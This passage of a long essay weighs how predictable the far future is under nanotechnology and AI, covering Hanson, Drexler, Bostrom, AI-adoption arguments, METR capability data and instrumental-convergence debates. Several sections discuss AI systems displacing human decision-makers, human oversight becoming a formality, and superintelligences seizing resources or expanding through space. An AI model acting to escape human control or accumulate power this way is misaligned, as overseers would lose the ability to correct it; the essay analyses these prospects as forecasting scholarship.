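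Hanson thought that sellers might respond by offering a few "lifestyle packages", which would cost most of a person's income and cover designs for clothes, furniture, food and so on. Packages could earn sellers more than separate designs. For example, Ann would pay $9 for furniture designs and $3 for clothing designs, and Ben would pay $3 and $9. A seller who charges $9 for each type sells one to each customer and takes $18. Charging $3 for each type brings in $12. But if the seller offers only a package at $12, both customers buy it, which brings in $24. The scheme depends on sellers being few or coordinating, and on stopping customers from sharing designs.

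Finally, Hanson supposes that a plant can copy itself in much less than a year. The first country or company to manage this could gain a large and sudden advantage. If a plant takes time T to copy itself and one country starts a time L before its rival, the leader will have about

2^(L/T)

times as many plants, until it runs short of materials or energy. With a lead of six months, a copying time of a year makes the ratio only 1.4. A copying time of a month makes it 64, and a copying time of a week makes it about 67 million. Hanson added that the advantage would also depend on how cheap ordinary production had already become, and on whether anyone had designed products worth making.

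These conditional forecasts are fairly good because most of them rest on how people have already behaved with computers, software and cable television. They also rely on the easily overlooked assumption that consumers still have an income when machines do nearly all the manufacturing, since in Hanson's forecasts they spend most of it on packages of designs. This is plausible without transformative AI, because people could still earn a living as designers, nurses or teachers. If AI did those jobs too, a forecaster would have to explain who was buying the packages and where their money came from.

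### Whether economics would still apply

Hanson had defended this approach years earlier. In September 1996 Anders Sandberg, who later studied the long-run future at Oxford, wrote on a mailing list that strong nanotechnology would make the economy "completely different". He thought an information-based economy might work in moderate cases, but that even that economy would fail if a superintelligence could rapidly improve itself.

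Hanson (1996), in *Re: SCI and ECON Nanatech*, thought this too strong. Nanotechnology would change the relative sizes of different production costs by unknown amounts, but he thought basic economic theory could make sense of all the possibilities. He complained that people too readily assumed they could not understand such a world. "You don't know what you can or can't understand until you try," he wrote, and he did not think people had really tried until they had used the best intellectual tools available.

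Hanson seems right that "completely different" is an exaggeration. If the price of bread falls by 90%, people will probably buy somewhat more bread and spend the rest of their savings on other things, whether the bread comes from a nanofactory or a bakery. But we could make sense of every possibility and still not know which one will happen. Economic theory can explain both a world where a factory copies itself in a week and one where it takes a year, and these worlds would have very different politics.

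Hanson's answer is also hard to use as evidence that nanotechnology is special. He has since applied the same economic tools to "ems", computer copies of human brains, and he thought in 1998 that we could understand much about minds more capable than our own. If economics works that widely, it also helps us forecast a future with AI, and nanotechnology's advantage is smaller. The advantage is larger if economics works only for agents like us, but then it lasts only as long as such agents are in charge.

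### Why people might still be hard to predict

In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit noted that learning about nanotechnology can make us feel we know less. It makes some futures look very unlikely, such as a mid-21st century heavily polluted by 20th-century factories. But it adds others to consider, from weapons that could devastate the world as thoroughly as a nuclear war to a stable peace with unprecedented health and wealth. I think the feeling is misleading in one respect, because those futures were possible before anyone had heard of them, and forecasters who had never considered them were more confident without being better informed.

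The three writers imagined four scenarios. In the first, everybody rushes to develop the technology, and a careless military research group builds a self-copying machine that consumes everything. In the second, frightened democracies ban the technology, research continues in secret, and an attack comes from a source nobody was watching. In the third, rival economic blocs develop it secretly in an arms race, each privately aiming to strike first. In the fourth, friendly governments share their research and keep the technology from dictators, wealth rises, and the natural world begins to recover.

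They offered these scenarios as aids to thought, not as predictions. They called the first absurd, because people would have read the warnings, and hoped that the second would prove absurd too. We can understand every step in the scenarios, such as trade unions lobbying to protect jobs, generals worrying about what their rivals could do, and researchers competing to publish. Yet the endings range from human extinction to lasting prosperity. The main difference between the arms race and the peaceful outcome is whether trade disputes between allies lead to secrecy, and political forecasters find that sort of thing hard to predict even a few years ahead. In the arms-race scenario, Japan's economic power has grown and it builds the first device. That was natural to imagine in 1991, but Japan's long stagnation began soon afterwards.

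Cheap weapons could make the outcome depend on numbers that nobody can estimate today. Open Philanthropy investigated this kind of manufacturing partly because of arguments that it could cause a global catastrophe. Suppose that each group able to make a sufficiently destructive weapon has a one in 100,000 chance of using it in any year, independently of the others. With 100,000 such groups, the total risk is about 63% a year. The long-run forecast is then easy, since civilisation would almost certainly not survive a decade. With a thousand groups, the risk is about 1% a year and the world would last a century on average, which makes the forecast hard. The number of groups depends on how widely governments let the technology spread.

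Forecasters would also need to know whether attack or defence has the advantage. Military planners in the 1991 arms-race scenario conclude that defences are possible in principle but will not be ready in time. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler now argues that AI could let countries deploy defensive systems so quickly and on such a scale that attacking becomes pointless. This does not contradict the earlier scenario, because he assumes different circumstances, including agreements that let each side check what the other is building. But similar rapid manufacturing favours the attacker in one case and the defender in the other, and forecasters cannot work out from physics alone which case will occur.

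Hanson (2013) made a more personal version of the objection in *My Critique Of Drexler*, a review of Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*. He called Drexler one of his heroes, agreed with him about the physics, and accepted seven of his economic conclusions, including that nanotechnology would shorten supply chains, reduce the relative demand for rare elements, and bring the cost of making most things close to the cost of energy, cooling and raw materials. But he thought Drexler's analysis of society was wrong.

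Drexler worried about military imbalances and terrorists because he imagined advanced nanotechnology arriving suddenly, but Hanson found no good argument for expecting this. A technology can make fast products without arriving quickly itself. Industry eventually produced jets that can circle the world in a day or two, but the first nation with any industry did not conquer the world. Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, engineers had come 10% to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology, with no sign of acceleration. At a steady pace, the rest would take roughly 60 to 240 more years, and Hanson estimated one to three centuries.

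Drexler replied that this measured the wrong thing. He said that most work called "nanotechnology" had been ordinary materials science, while chemists and molecular biologists had gone from building precise structures of hundreds of atoms to structures of many millions. He also said he was describing what could happen, not predicting that it would. Hanson accepted that Drexler had not pressed the claim that nanotechnology would come soon, but still thought Drexler's social analysis relied on it coming suddenly.

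Hanson and Drexler also disagreed about whether abundance would reduce conflict. Hanson took Drexler to be saying that people would feel they had enough. He objected that rich people keep working hard to get richer, so those with less energy, fewer materials or worse designs would still feel poor and struggle to catch up. Drexler answered that he had been writing about the vital interests of nations, not personal satisfaction. Hanson found it hard to imagine nations losing interest in resources that their citizens still wanted. Both understood the world they were discussing and agreed about what its machines could do, but they could not agree on whether it would be more peaceful than ours. Szabo, an enthusiast for Drexler's method, had warned that social theories are much more likely to change than mature physics, and this dispute seems to support his warning.

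### Whether either technology would soon lead to the other

So far we have assumed that people stay in charge, but in Hanson's 1998 symposium on Vinge, Bostrom gave a reason to think they might not for long. He considered superintelligence and nanotechnology the two most important upcoming technologies. He thought it unclear which would come first, but believed that either would fairly soon lead to the other.

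A superintelligence could presumably design nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology, in turn, would make it easy to build computers more powerful than the human brain, but researchers would still have to find the software. They might train neural networks, evolve programs, or scan outstanding human brains in enough detail to run them as programs (uploading). Bostrom's intuition was that, with enough hardware, methods that don't copy a brain could succeed in as little as a few years. If such software proved very hard to create, the first superintelligences might be uploads. If uploading also failed, superintelligence would be delayed.

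Drexler's rod computer suggests that a world with advanced nanotechnology would not be short of computing power. One watt would run about 17 million of them, which together would perform about 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* Bostrom estimated that human-level intelligence needs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, so a single watt could be enough. The comparison is crude, because nobody knows how many computer operations it takes to match what a brain does.

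That world would also have a strong reason to develop better AI. Bostrom thought that with nanotechnology alone, designing complicated machines and medical instruments would still be a huge task, and that it would take several years before most things were made with nanotechnology. Whoever automated design would have an enormous commercial and military advantage. Hanson's home factories would already need software that can diagnose and repair almost every fault without human help, so part of the work would be done before the competition to automate design began.

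Uploads would complicate matters because they would have human motives. They belong to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and he thought we could hope to understand such minds. Forecasts based on human nature might therefore still work after uploads arrive, though perhaps not for long in calendar time, because an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a thousand years in each calendar year.

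In practice AI has come first, at least in part, and Drexler thinks it has revived his own project. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler (2024) recalls proposing in 1981 that engineers design new proteins, the folded molecules that carry out most functions in living cells, and use them as the first molecular machinery. Protein design turned out to be possible but very difficult, and he describes the following 40 years as disappointing. Then AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, removed the main obstacle.

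Engineers would still have to go from proteins through several further generations of materials and devices. Drexler expects design to delay them at each stage, and AI to determine how fast the work goes. He now writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary".

This matters a good deal for the comparison because it comes from the person who did most to present nanotechnology as a revolution of its own. If he is right, the nanotechnology world imagined in the 1990s, with its advanced factories and human designers, may never exist. But AlphaFold is a narrow system, not a superintelligence, and nothing it does requires people to give up control. Similar systems might take engineers all the way to nanotechnology while people kept making the decisions. That would require AI to become good enough to design the machines without soon becoming good enough to do nearly everything else.

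### How long the gap could last

Suppose that nanotechnology does come first, and that superintelligence then has a 10% chance of arriving in each later year. Suppose too that forecasts which assume human decision-makers fail when it arrives. We can use the formula for the lifetime of a state of affairs, with r = 0.1. The forecasts hold for 1/r years on average, which is ten years. The chance that they still hold after thirty is

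e^(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 5%

(Multiplying year by year over thirty years gives 4%.) After a century the chance is about one in 20,000. Those first years might be useful to someone planning a pension, but they hardly matter for a forecast of the year 3000.

The 10% is only an illustration, and the conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure. For the gap to have an even chance of lasting three centuries, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 430, less than a fortieth of 10%. For a 90% chance, it would have to be about one in 2,850.

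Uncertainty about the rate raises the chance of a long gap, just as it did for lock-in. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that some permanent barrier prevents superintelligence, and an 80% chance that the yearly risk of superintelligence is 10%. The probability that people are still in charge is then about 24% after thirty years and still 20% after three centuries, nearly all of it from the case with the barrier. If thirty years did pass without superintelligence, she should raise her probability for the barrier from 20% to about 83%, and so expect the remaining gap to be longer than she would have predicted at the start.

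One possible barrier is that the software is too hard to write, even with almost unlimited computing power, and that uploading fails too. This was easier to believe in 1998, before AI systems began to prove hard theorems on hardware far less efficient than Drexler's. They may still stall before they exceed the best people in nearly every field, but it would be surprising if they stalled for centuries while computing power became thousands of times cheaper.

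Progress in general might also slow down. Hanson pointed out that Drexler's physics is consistent with technology improving ten times more slowly than today, for thousands of years, while incomes fall to subsistence. People might then remain in charge for a very long time. But nanotechnology would probably also take much longer to arrive, and once self-copying factories exist, research seems unlikely to stall unless a war or another disaster stops it.

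People could instead decide to prevent superintelligence. This would be difficult in a world of home factories, because anyone could make powerful computers out of cheap materials, and a single rod computer would be too small to see. Governments would have to keep controlling what the factories could make, or keep watching what people did with them. If a ban depended on one state, and that state had the same yearly risk of ending as the empires in Ciliberti's data, the ban would have about a 37% chance of lasting three centuries. It could have a better chance if successive states renewed it, but each would be giving up an advantage that a rival might take. A government able to enforce the ban for a thousand years would also have unusual power over everything else, so its character might be the most important thing to forecast.

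The gap would matter much less if people stayed in charge after superintelligence arrived. Drexler expects that they could do this by giving AI systems limited tasks and choosing between plans themselves. Forecasts that assume human decision-makers would then be about equally reliable whichever technology came first.

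## The view that AI will work through familiar institutions

Others, like Drexler, expect people to stay in charge. They think companies, laws and habits will set the pace of change, as they did with electricity and computers, even when machines are much cleverer than people. If they are right, forecasters can treat AI like other powerful technologies.

### A surge instead of a singularity

The philosopher Max More made an early version of this argument in Hanson's 1998 symposium on Vinge. He was sure that people would eventually build AI as capable as a person. But he doubted that superintelligence would follow immediately, and doubted even more that it would transform the world within weeks.

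He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to use it to make themselves much more intelligent. A machine that thought like a person but faster might also fail to improve itself much, because it would still need better ideas about how intelligence works.

Even a true superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Max More therefore thought it would work mostly at the pace of the organisations around it, and he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much improvement in productivity.

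Some arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for thinking and six for laboratory work, trials and approval. If AI does the thinking a thousand times faster, four years become a day and a half, but the drug still takes six years. The whole process is only 1.67 times faster. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

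1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. This can never exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s is. When f is 40% the limit is 1.67, and when f is 99% the limit is 100.

More's argument therefore depends on f staying well below 100%, and he named one case in which it might not. He wrote that physical changes would take time unless mature nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence. A superintelligence could build and test things quickly from the start in a world that already had self-copying factories. So his argument is weakest if nanotechnology comes first, which is supposed to be the easier case to foresee.

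More also thought that one superintelligence, or a few, would not speed up the economy much. That may be true, but software is easy to copy, so there might soon be more than a few. He accepted that change would be faster if superintelligence became widespread, though he still did not expect a sudden break.

### Invention, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the argument its best-known modern form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can control and that will spread as earlier tools did. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

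Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, their application in products, and their adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. After a laboratory releases a better model, a hospital that wants to use it still has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and perhaps reorganise its wards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if invention is fast.

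Electricity is the main precedent for this view. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, a change that took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the measures that show AI spreading faster than electricity are misleading. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used AI that generates text or images, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

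They wrote this before AI systems had proved famous theorems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think that how fast society changes will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

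Kapoor and his co-authors sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. A common reply is that new drugs must go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and his co-authors agree, but go on to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work faster.

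This makes their view more useful for policy but less useful for prediction. If people can speed up clinical trials, the six years in the drug example are partly a political choice. A forecaster who relies on institutions being slow must then predict whether people will keep them that way, and the pressure to speed them up may be strong when a faster procedure would save many lives.

Normal technologies have also been hard to forecast over long periods. An engineer in 1900 could have expected electricity to take decades to reach most factories without having any idea who would win the wars of the next half-century or what governments would look like afterwards. If AI is a normal technology, its spread over the next few decades may resemble that of earlier technologies, but the year 3000 is about as hard to predict as it would be without AI.

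### Intelligence as a resource

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as others describe it, is a realistic prospect, which is partly why they expect people to stay in charge. Drexler does not share this doubt, but he argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that superintelligent capabilities can exist without any superintelligent being that has plans of its own. He describes intelligence as a resource that people can direct, somewhat as they direct electricity.

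He thinks we expect an intelligent machine to want things because every intelligence we have met evolved, and animals that didn't try to survive left no descendants. Developers train AI models to perform tasks, and the training objective doesn't include the model's survival. Companies can also stop a model from learning after training and use copies of it in thousands of different roles.

To show how such models could be used safely, Drexler describes how people build spacecraft. Planning teams propose designs, decision-makers choose one, other teams carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets, and inspectors look for problems. No single person understands the whole project. AI systems could do the planning, the work and the inspecting at a superhuman level, while people choose between plans with AI advice. A system that must finish one job on time and within budget has no obvious reason to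 seize more resources. Rival systems could check one another's work, so nobody would have to trust any one of them completely.

Even if this works, people would have far more power to carry out their decisions, so a forecaster would have to predict decisions with larger consequences without knowing any more about how people make them.

It is less clear that the arrangement would last. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that he says little about when people would want AI agents that act on their own. One obvious case is competition, which Vinge thought would favour machines without strict rules. A trading firm or an army that has to wait an hour for a human to choose between plans may lose to a rival that lets an AI choose in a second, even if the human chooses well.

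Human choice could also become a formality. Suppose a minister receives three plans, each thousands of pages long, and an AI summary that recommends one of them. She may accept the recommendation every time because she has no better way to judge. The constitution would be unchanged, but a forecaster would need to study how the AI makes its recommendations rather than how ministers decide.

Drexler also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about obstacles. He expects AI to get round many of them by replacing whole processes and by "bypassing inflexible organizations entirely". He expects people to keep delegating tasks and reviewing the results, but the particular hospitals, ministries and companies that slow things down today may not survive.

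### Hanson's world of copied minds

Hanson made the fullest attempt to forecast a society of machine minds with standard social science. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which ems, or computer copies of human brains, do nearly all the work. He assumed that engineers would learn to copy brains before anyone built human-level AI another way, that ems would be cheap to run and copy, and that no government would effectively prevent the copying. He then used established results from economics, physics and other fields to work out what would follow, including how ems would live in cities and choose friends.

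His wage forecast shows how the method works. If the hardware, power and cooling for one em accountant cost $1 an hour, and firms pay accountants $40 an hour, then anyone who makes another copy of a good accountant gains $39 an hour. People keep making copies until the wage falls to almost $1. Because copies of one willing accountant could fill the entire profession, Hanson expected most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. Ordinary humans could not live on such wages and would depend on investments or charity.

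Cheap workers would also speed up growth. A common textbook formula for a country's output is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where K is the amount of equipment, L is the amount of labour, and A measures how productively the country uses them. Doubling the equipment alone raises output by only 23%, because there are no extra people to operate it. Doubling both equipment and labour doubles output. Today labour grows slowly because children take about twenty years to grow up, but factories could turn out ems as fast as they turned out computers. Hanson estimated that the economy might double every month or so, compared with about every 15 years in recent decades. Twelve doublings in a year would make it about 4,000 times larger.

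Each step follows from the one before, but some depend on conditions that might not hold. If one company owned every good em accountant, it could limit the number of copies and keep the price of their work high. Governments could also limit copying by law. Hanson expected competition to prevent this, since a country that allowed free copying would soon outgrow one that did not. But competition would not help if a single government, or a binding agreement among several, controlled every country.

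Hanson's assumption that advanced AI will come from copying human brains has already begun to look doubtful, because the capable AI of 2026 is trained software and nobody has copied a human brain. His argument about wages still holds up well, because it requires only workers that are cheap to copy. A company need not pay its software, so the price of the work would fall towards the cost of computing. His argument about growth also holds if AI and robots can replace nearly all human labour. His claims about the friendships, habits and ambitions of ems are much less secure, because they depend on ems having human minds.

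The fate of ordinary people depends on whether ems respect property rights. Hanson thought ems would have a reason to, because they would use the same laws to protect their property from one another. This seems reasonable for a while, but human owners would contribute almost nothing, and powerful groups have often taken property from weak ones without abolishing property altogether.

Even if everything in the book were correct, it would cover only a short period. Hanson suggested that the age of em might last only a year or two before another change just as large. A typical em might experience two years as about two thousand, but they would make up only about 0.2% of the calendar time between now and the year 3000. If Hanson has succeeded in forecasting a strange society, that counts against Vinge's claim that such a society is unknowable, but it does not show that social scientists can forecast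 beyond the next transition or the one after that.

### Rapid progress and small economic effects

Both sides can cite evidence from late 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

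AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week study, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

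Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must have become for overall AI progress to double in speed. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that power. If computing power grows at its old rate, the methods must improve two to three times faster than before to double overall progress. Improving them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of the amount of work, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work. Later discoveries also take more effort because the easiest come first, and Cotra's rough final estimate is a tenfold increase.

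So researchers who work ten times faster make AI improve only twice as fast. This closely resembles More's argument, with experiments as the obstacle, and it comes from a company that uses AI as eagerly as any. But Cotra draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Even a twofold gain can make growth very fast, because better models speed up the research that produces the next models. She calculates that if these gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

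The wider economy has changed much less. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending on them had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Adding the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%.

These figures measure the effect of extra spending. They exclude any gain from workers producing more with AI, which matters more to the argument about adoption. Furman believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption was growing quickly but most firms used AI little or not at all. They thought the recent rise in American productivity probably had causes that predate the spread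 of generative AI.

Slow adoption explains part of the contrast, but AI is also worse at some kinds of work than its test scores suggest. Developers can train a model on programming and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but this is much harder when success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

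*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, it estimates that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in the OpenAI data and 41 times as long as those in the Google data.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would close the gap in 18 months. It will probably take longer, because Naam found that horizons on real work were growing more slowly than the extrapolations. If they doubled once a year, it would take five years. The difference between 18 months and five years matters a great deal to an investor, or to a government deciding what to regulate next year, but it has little effect on a forecast of the year 3000.

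### If AIs ran the organisations that adopt AI

Nearly all the evidence of slow adoption comes from organisations run by people. Managers have to learn what AI can do, staff have to retrain, and departments resist changes that would reduce their power. Few of these obstacles would remain in a company whose managers and staff were AIs, and its owners could replace every worker with a better model in an afternoon.

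Today's productivity figures are therefore weak evidence about such a world. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that people will always run most organisations and a 50% chance that AIs will run most of them by 2060. She might put the chance of seeing only small productivity gains by 2026 at 95% in the first case and 90% in the second. The two are close because people would be running nearly everything in 2026 either way. Seeing small gains should then raise her probability that people will always run most organisations from 50% to only about 51%.

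AI-run companies could take over even if established companies never changed. If AI-run firms began with 1% of a market and grew 5% a year faster than their rivals, they would have half the market after about 94 years. If they grew 30% a year faster, it would take about 18 years. Even a small advantage would be enough to transform the economy long before the year 3000, as long as it persisted and nobody stopped the AI-run firms.

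*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* takes this possibility to an extreme. Its author usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects, and accepts that regulation and politics will slow it down "for a while". But he imagines a company or country landing 10,000 robots on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, where they need no planning permission and take nobody's job. The robots double in number every year for ten years, reaching about ten million, and then every six months for another ten years, reaching about ten trillion.

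The scenario assumes that robots can make every part of themselves, including advanced computer chips, and nobody knows when that will be possible. But it does show that obstacles such as permits and retraining slow growth only when it depends on people who cannot avoid them, as growth on Earth does.

AI-run organisations would still face some obstacles. A trial that checks whether a drug is safe over five years takes five years unless someone finds a substitute for waiting, and a company on Earth still needs land, energy and customers. The law could also seriously limit these organisations. Courts might refuse to let an AI sign contracts or own property, and governments could require a human to approve important decisions. Institutions can hold back a technology that already works. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers,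 and bans on AI legal advice.

These cases can't show whether institutions would keep doing so for centuries. Each successive government would have to give up an advantage, as it would under a ban on superintelligence. People might manage this, particularly if AI helped them enforce an agreement. If they didn't, AIs would replace human managers and officials, and forecasters would need to know what those AIs were trying to achieve, because they could no longer rely on what they knew about the people.

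## Why the goals of a superintelligence may reveal the destination

Knowing the goals of the AIs in charge might help a forecaster more than knowing all about people. People often fail to achieve their goals, so even a complete list of what everyone wanted in 1900 would have been a poor guide to the year 2000. A more capable agent would fail less often, so we might be able to predict where the world will end up from that agent's goals, even if we could not foresee how it would get there.

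### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Yudkowsky, who in 1998 had expected superintelligence to undermine most of our grounds for prediction, later made this argument with Nate Soares. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program that plays far better than any person. We could not predict its moves in a game against us, because anyone who could would play at least as well as it does, but we could easily predict that it would win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as AIs acting in the real world get smarter, their actions will become harder to predict, but their success in achieving their goals will become easier to predict.

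Chess ratings show how quickly the result becomes certain. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%.

Bostrom's traveller was also easier to predict at the end of her journey than along the way. In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains what such a forecast requires. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport from any starting point if he knows that his friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads.

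A reader objected in the discussion thread *seq rerun belief in intelligence* that this has nothing to do with intelligence. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that about half of a large number of tosses will be heads. With a coin, though, the odds for each toss are enough to work out the odds for the total. Predicting Garry Kasparov's result also requires knowing that he is trying to win, as another reader remarked in a comment on *belief in intelligence*. Suppose a weak player writes down the odds she would give to each of his possible moves, and a computer then picks moves at random using her odds. The computer would play no better than she does, and a grandmaster would beat it easily.

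So the method works only if we know the goal. If the passenger didn't know whether his friend was driving to the airport or to the dentist, he could infer from his friend's skill only that they would reach the friend's destination. Even when we know the goal, the forecast is coarse, since "Kasparov wins" covers an enormous number of final positions.

### The track hypothesis

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) thought there might be only a few serious candidates for the goals of whoever will be in charge. He had posted the central section to a mailing list in February 1997 as *Attractors and Values*. He used "attractor" to mean a state of the world towards which many different courses of history lead.

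He illustrated the idea with a story that he admitted was somewhat ludicrous. In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions arises, each with roughly equal probability. That religion is zealous enough to dominate its culture, uses drugs and implanted electrodes to win and keep converts, and takes over the Earth. It then turns as much of the universe as it can into whatever it values most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a prayer. Someone living before either religion existed could give each outcome about a 50% chance, but someone living shortly after one arose could be nearly certain of the outcome, even with thousands of years of history still to come.

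Bostrom called a course of development a track if a civilisation that starts along it is unlikely to leave it. His track hypothesis is that civilisations roughly like ours face either one track or a small number of them. The argument he sketched goes roughly like this:

1. Better technology and understanding make agents more able to bring the world into line with their desires.
2. Agents will also become able to change their desires, and will do so according to their higher-order desires, meaning their desires about what to desire.
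3. The influential agents have only a few desires at the highest level.
4. The route to each corresponding state of the world is much the same wherever a civilisation starts.
5. Therefore, there are only a few tracks.

A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes has a higher-order desire. If a pill could remove her craving, she would take it, and we could predict her later behaviour from the wish instead of the craving. Bostrom thought technologies for changing one's own desires might make the long run much easier to predict. A forecaster would mainly need to know the physical constraints and the higher-order desires of whoever had the most power when the technologies arrived. In a mailing-list post that July, Bostrom added that the higher-order desires of influential people in the society that builds the first superintelligence could arguably determine everything that happens afterwards,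 within a growing sphere centred on the Earth.

His candidates for basic values were pleasure, what people on average now want to want, consciousness or religious experience, reproduction, practical power such as safety and computing, and annihilation. Annihilation was also a possible track because it could happen without anyone wanting it. He left out golf because he thought golfers play for fun and would stop if they could have much more fun by stimulating their brains directly.

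I suspect that many golfers would refuse, because they value playing golf and not only the enjoyment it gives them. If so, there are far more than six basic values, and the third premise is doubtful. Bostrom did not commit to any item on the list. When he returned to the hypothesis in Hanson's 1998 symposium, he concentrated on the values of the people who create the first superintelligence. That makes the third premise more plausible, because a small group is more likely to agree than humanity as a whole, but it also makes the forecast depend on which group succeeds. Nobody in 1997 could have named the companies that lead AI in 2026, because they did not exist yet.

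We can change the far future only if the world could take more than one path, in which case we might influence which one it takes.

The argument assumes that agents will eventually be able to build what they want, and Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture supports this. A capability that researchers neglect may still arrive by an indirect route, or once general progress has made it easy to develop with very little effort. In the long run, agents' goals would determine which physically possible outcomes they brought about.

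A single agent in full control might be an exception. Bostrom (2012) mentions in *The Superintelligent Will* that a world government might choose not to develop technologies that would make rebellion easier. The world's eventual capabilities would then depend on the government's goals as well as on physics.

### Behaviour that many goals have in common

Some actions are useful for almost any goal, so we might predict that a superintelligence will take them even if we don't know what it wants. Bostrom's main long-range example is expansion into space. An agent could launch one self-copying probe, whose descendants would spread from star to star. That single launch could give it the resources of a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to defend the planet, or to run computers that worked out how to manage it better.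 An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep collecting resources to recheck its count, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this kind of claim with decision theory. He represents an agent's desires as a number for each way the world could turn out, draws the numbers at random, and asks which choices a rational agent would be more likely to make. He finds that it would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. More generally, something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting, which is why Gallow isn't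 trying to become a billionaire even though he could do a lot with a billion dollars.

Gallow's results assume that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible ones, but nobody would build an AI that way. Companies are more likely to want profits or scientific discoveries, and extra resources usually help with both. Expansion into space therefore seems a reasonable forecast for an agent with an open-ended goal, no rivals, and probes that take few resources to build. It is a poor forecast for AIs that do limited tasks, which is how Drexler expects people to use them.

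We have seen no sign that any other civilisation has expanded through space. In 1997 Bostrom thought the most likely explanation was that intelligent life is extremely rare, but he also took seriously the possibility that every superintelligence discovers some good reason not to expand. In that case advanced civilisations would be highly predictable, but forecasts of expansion would be wrong.

### Where the uncertainty goes

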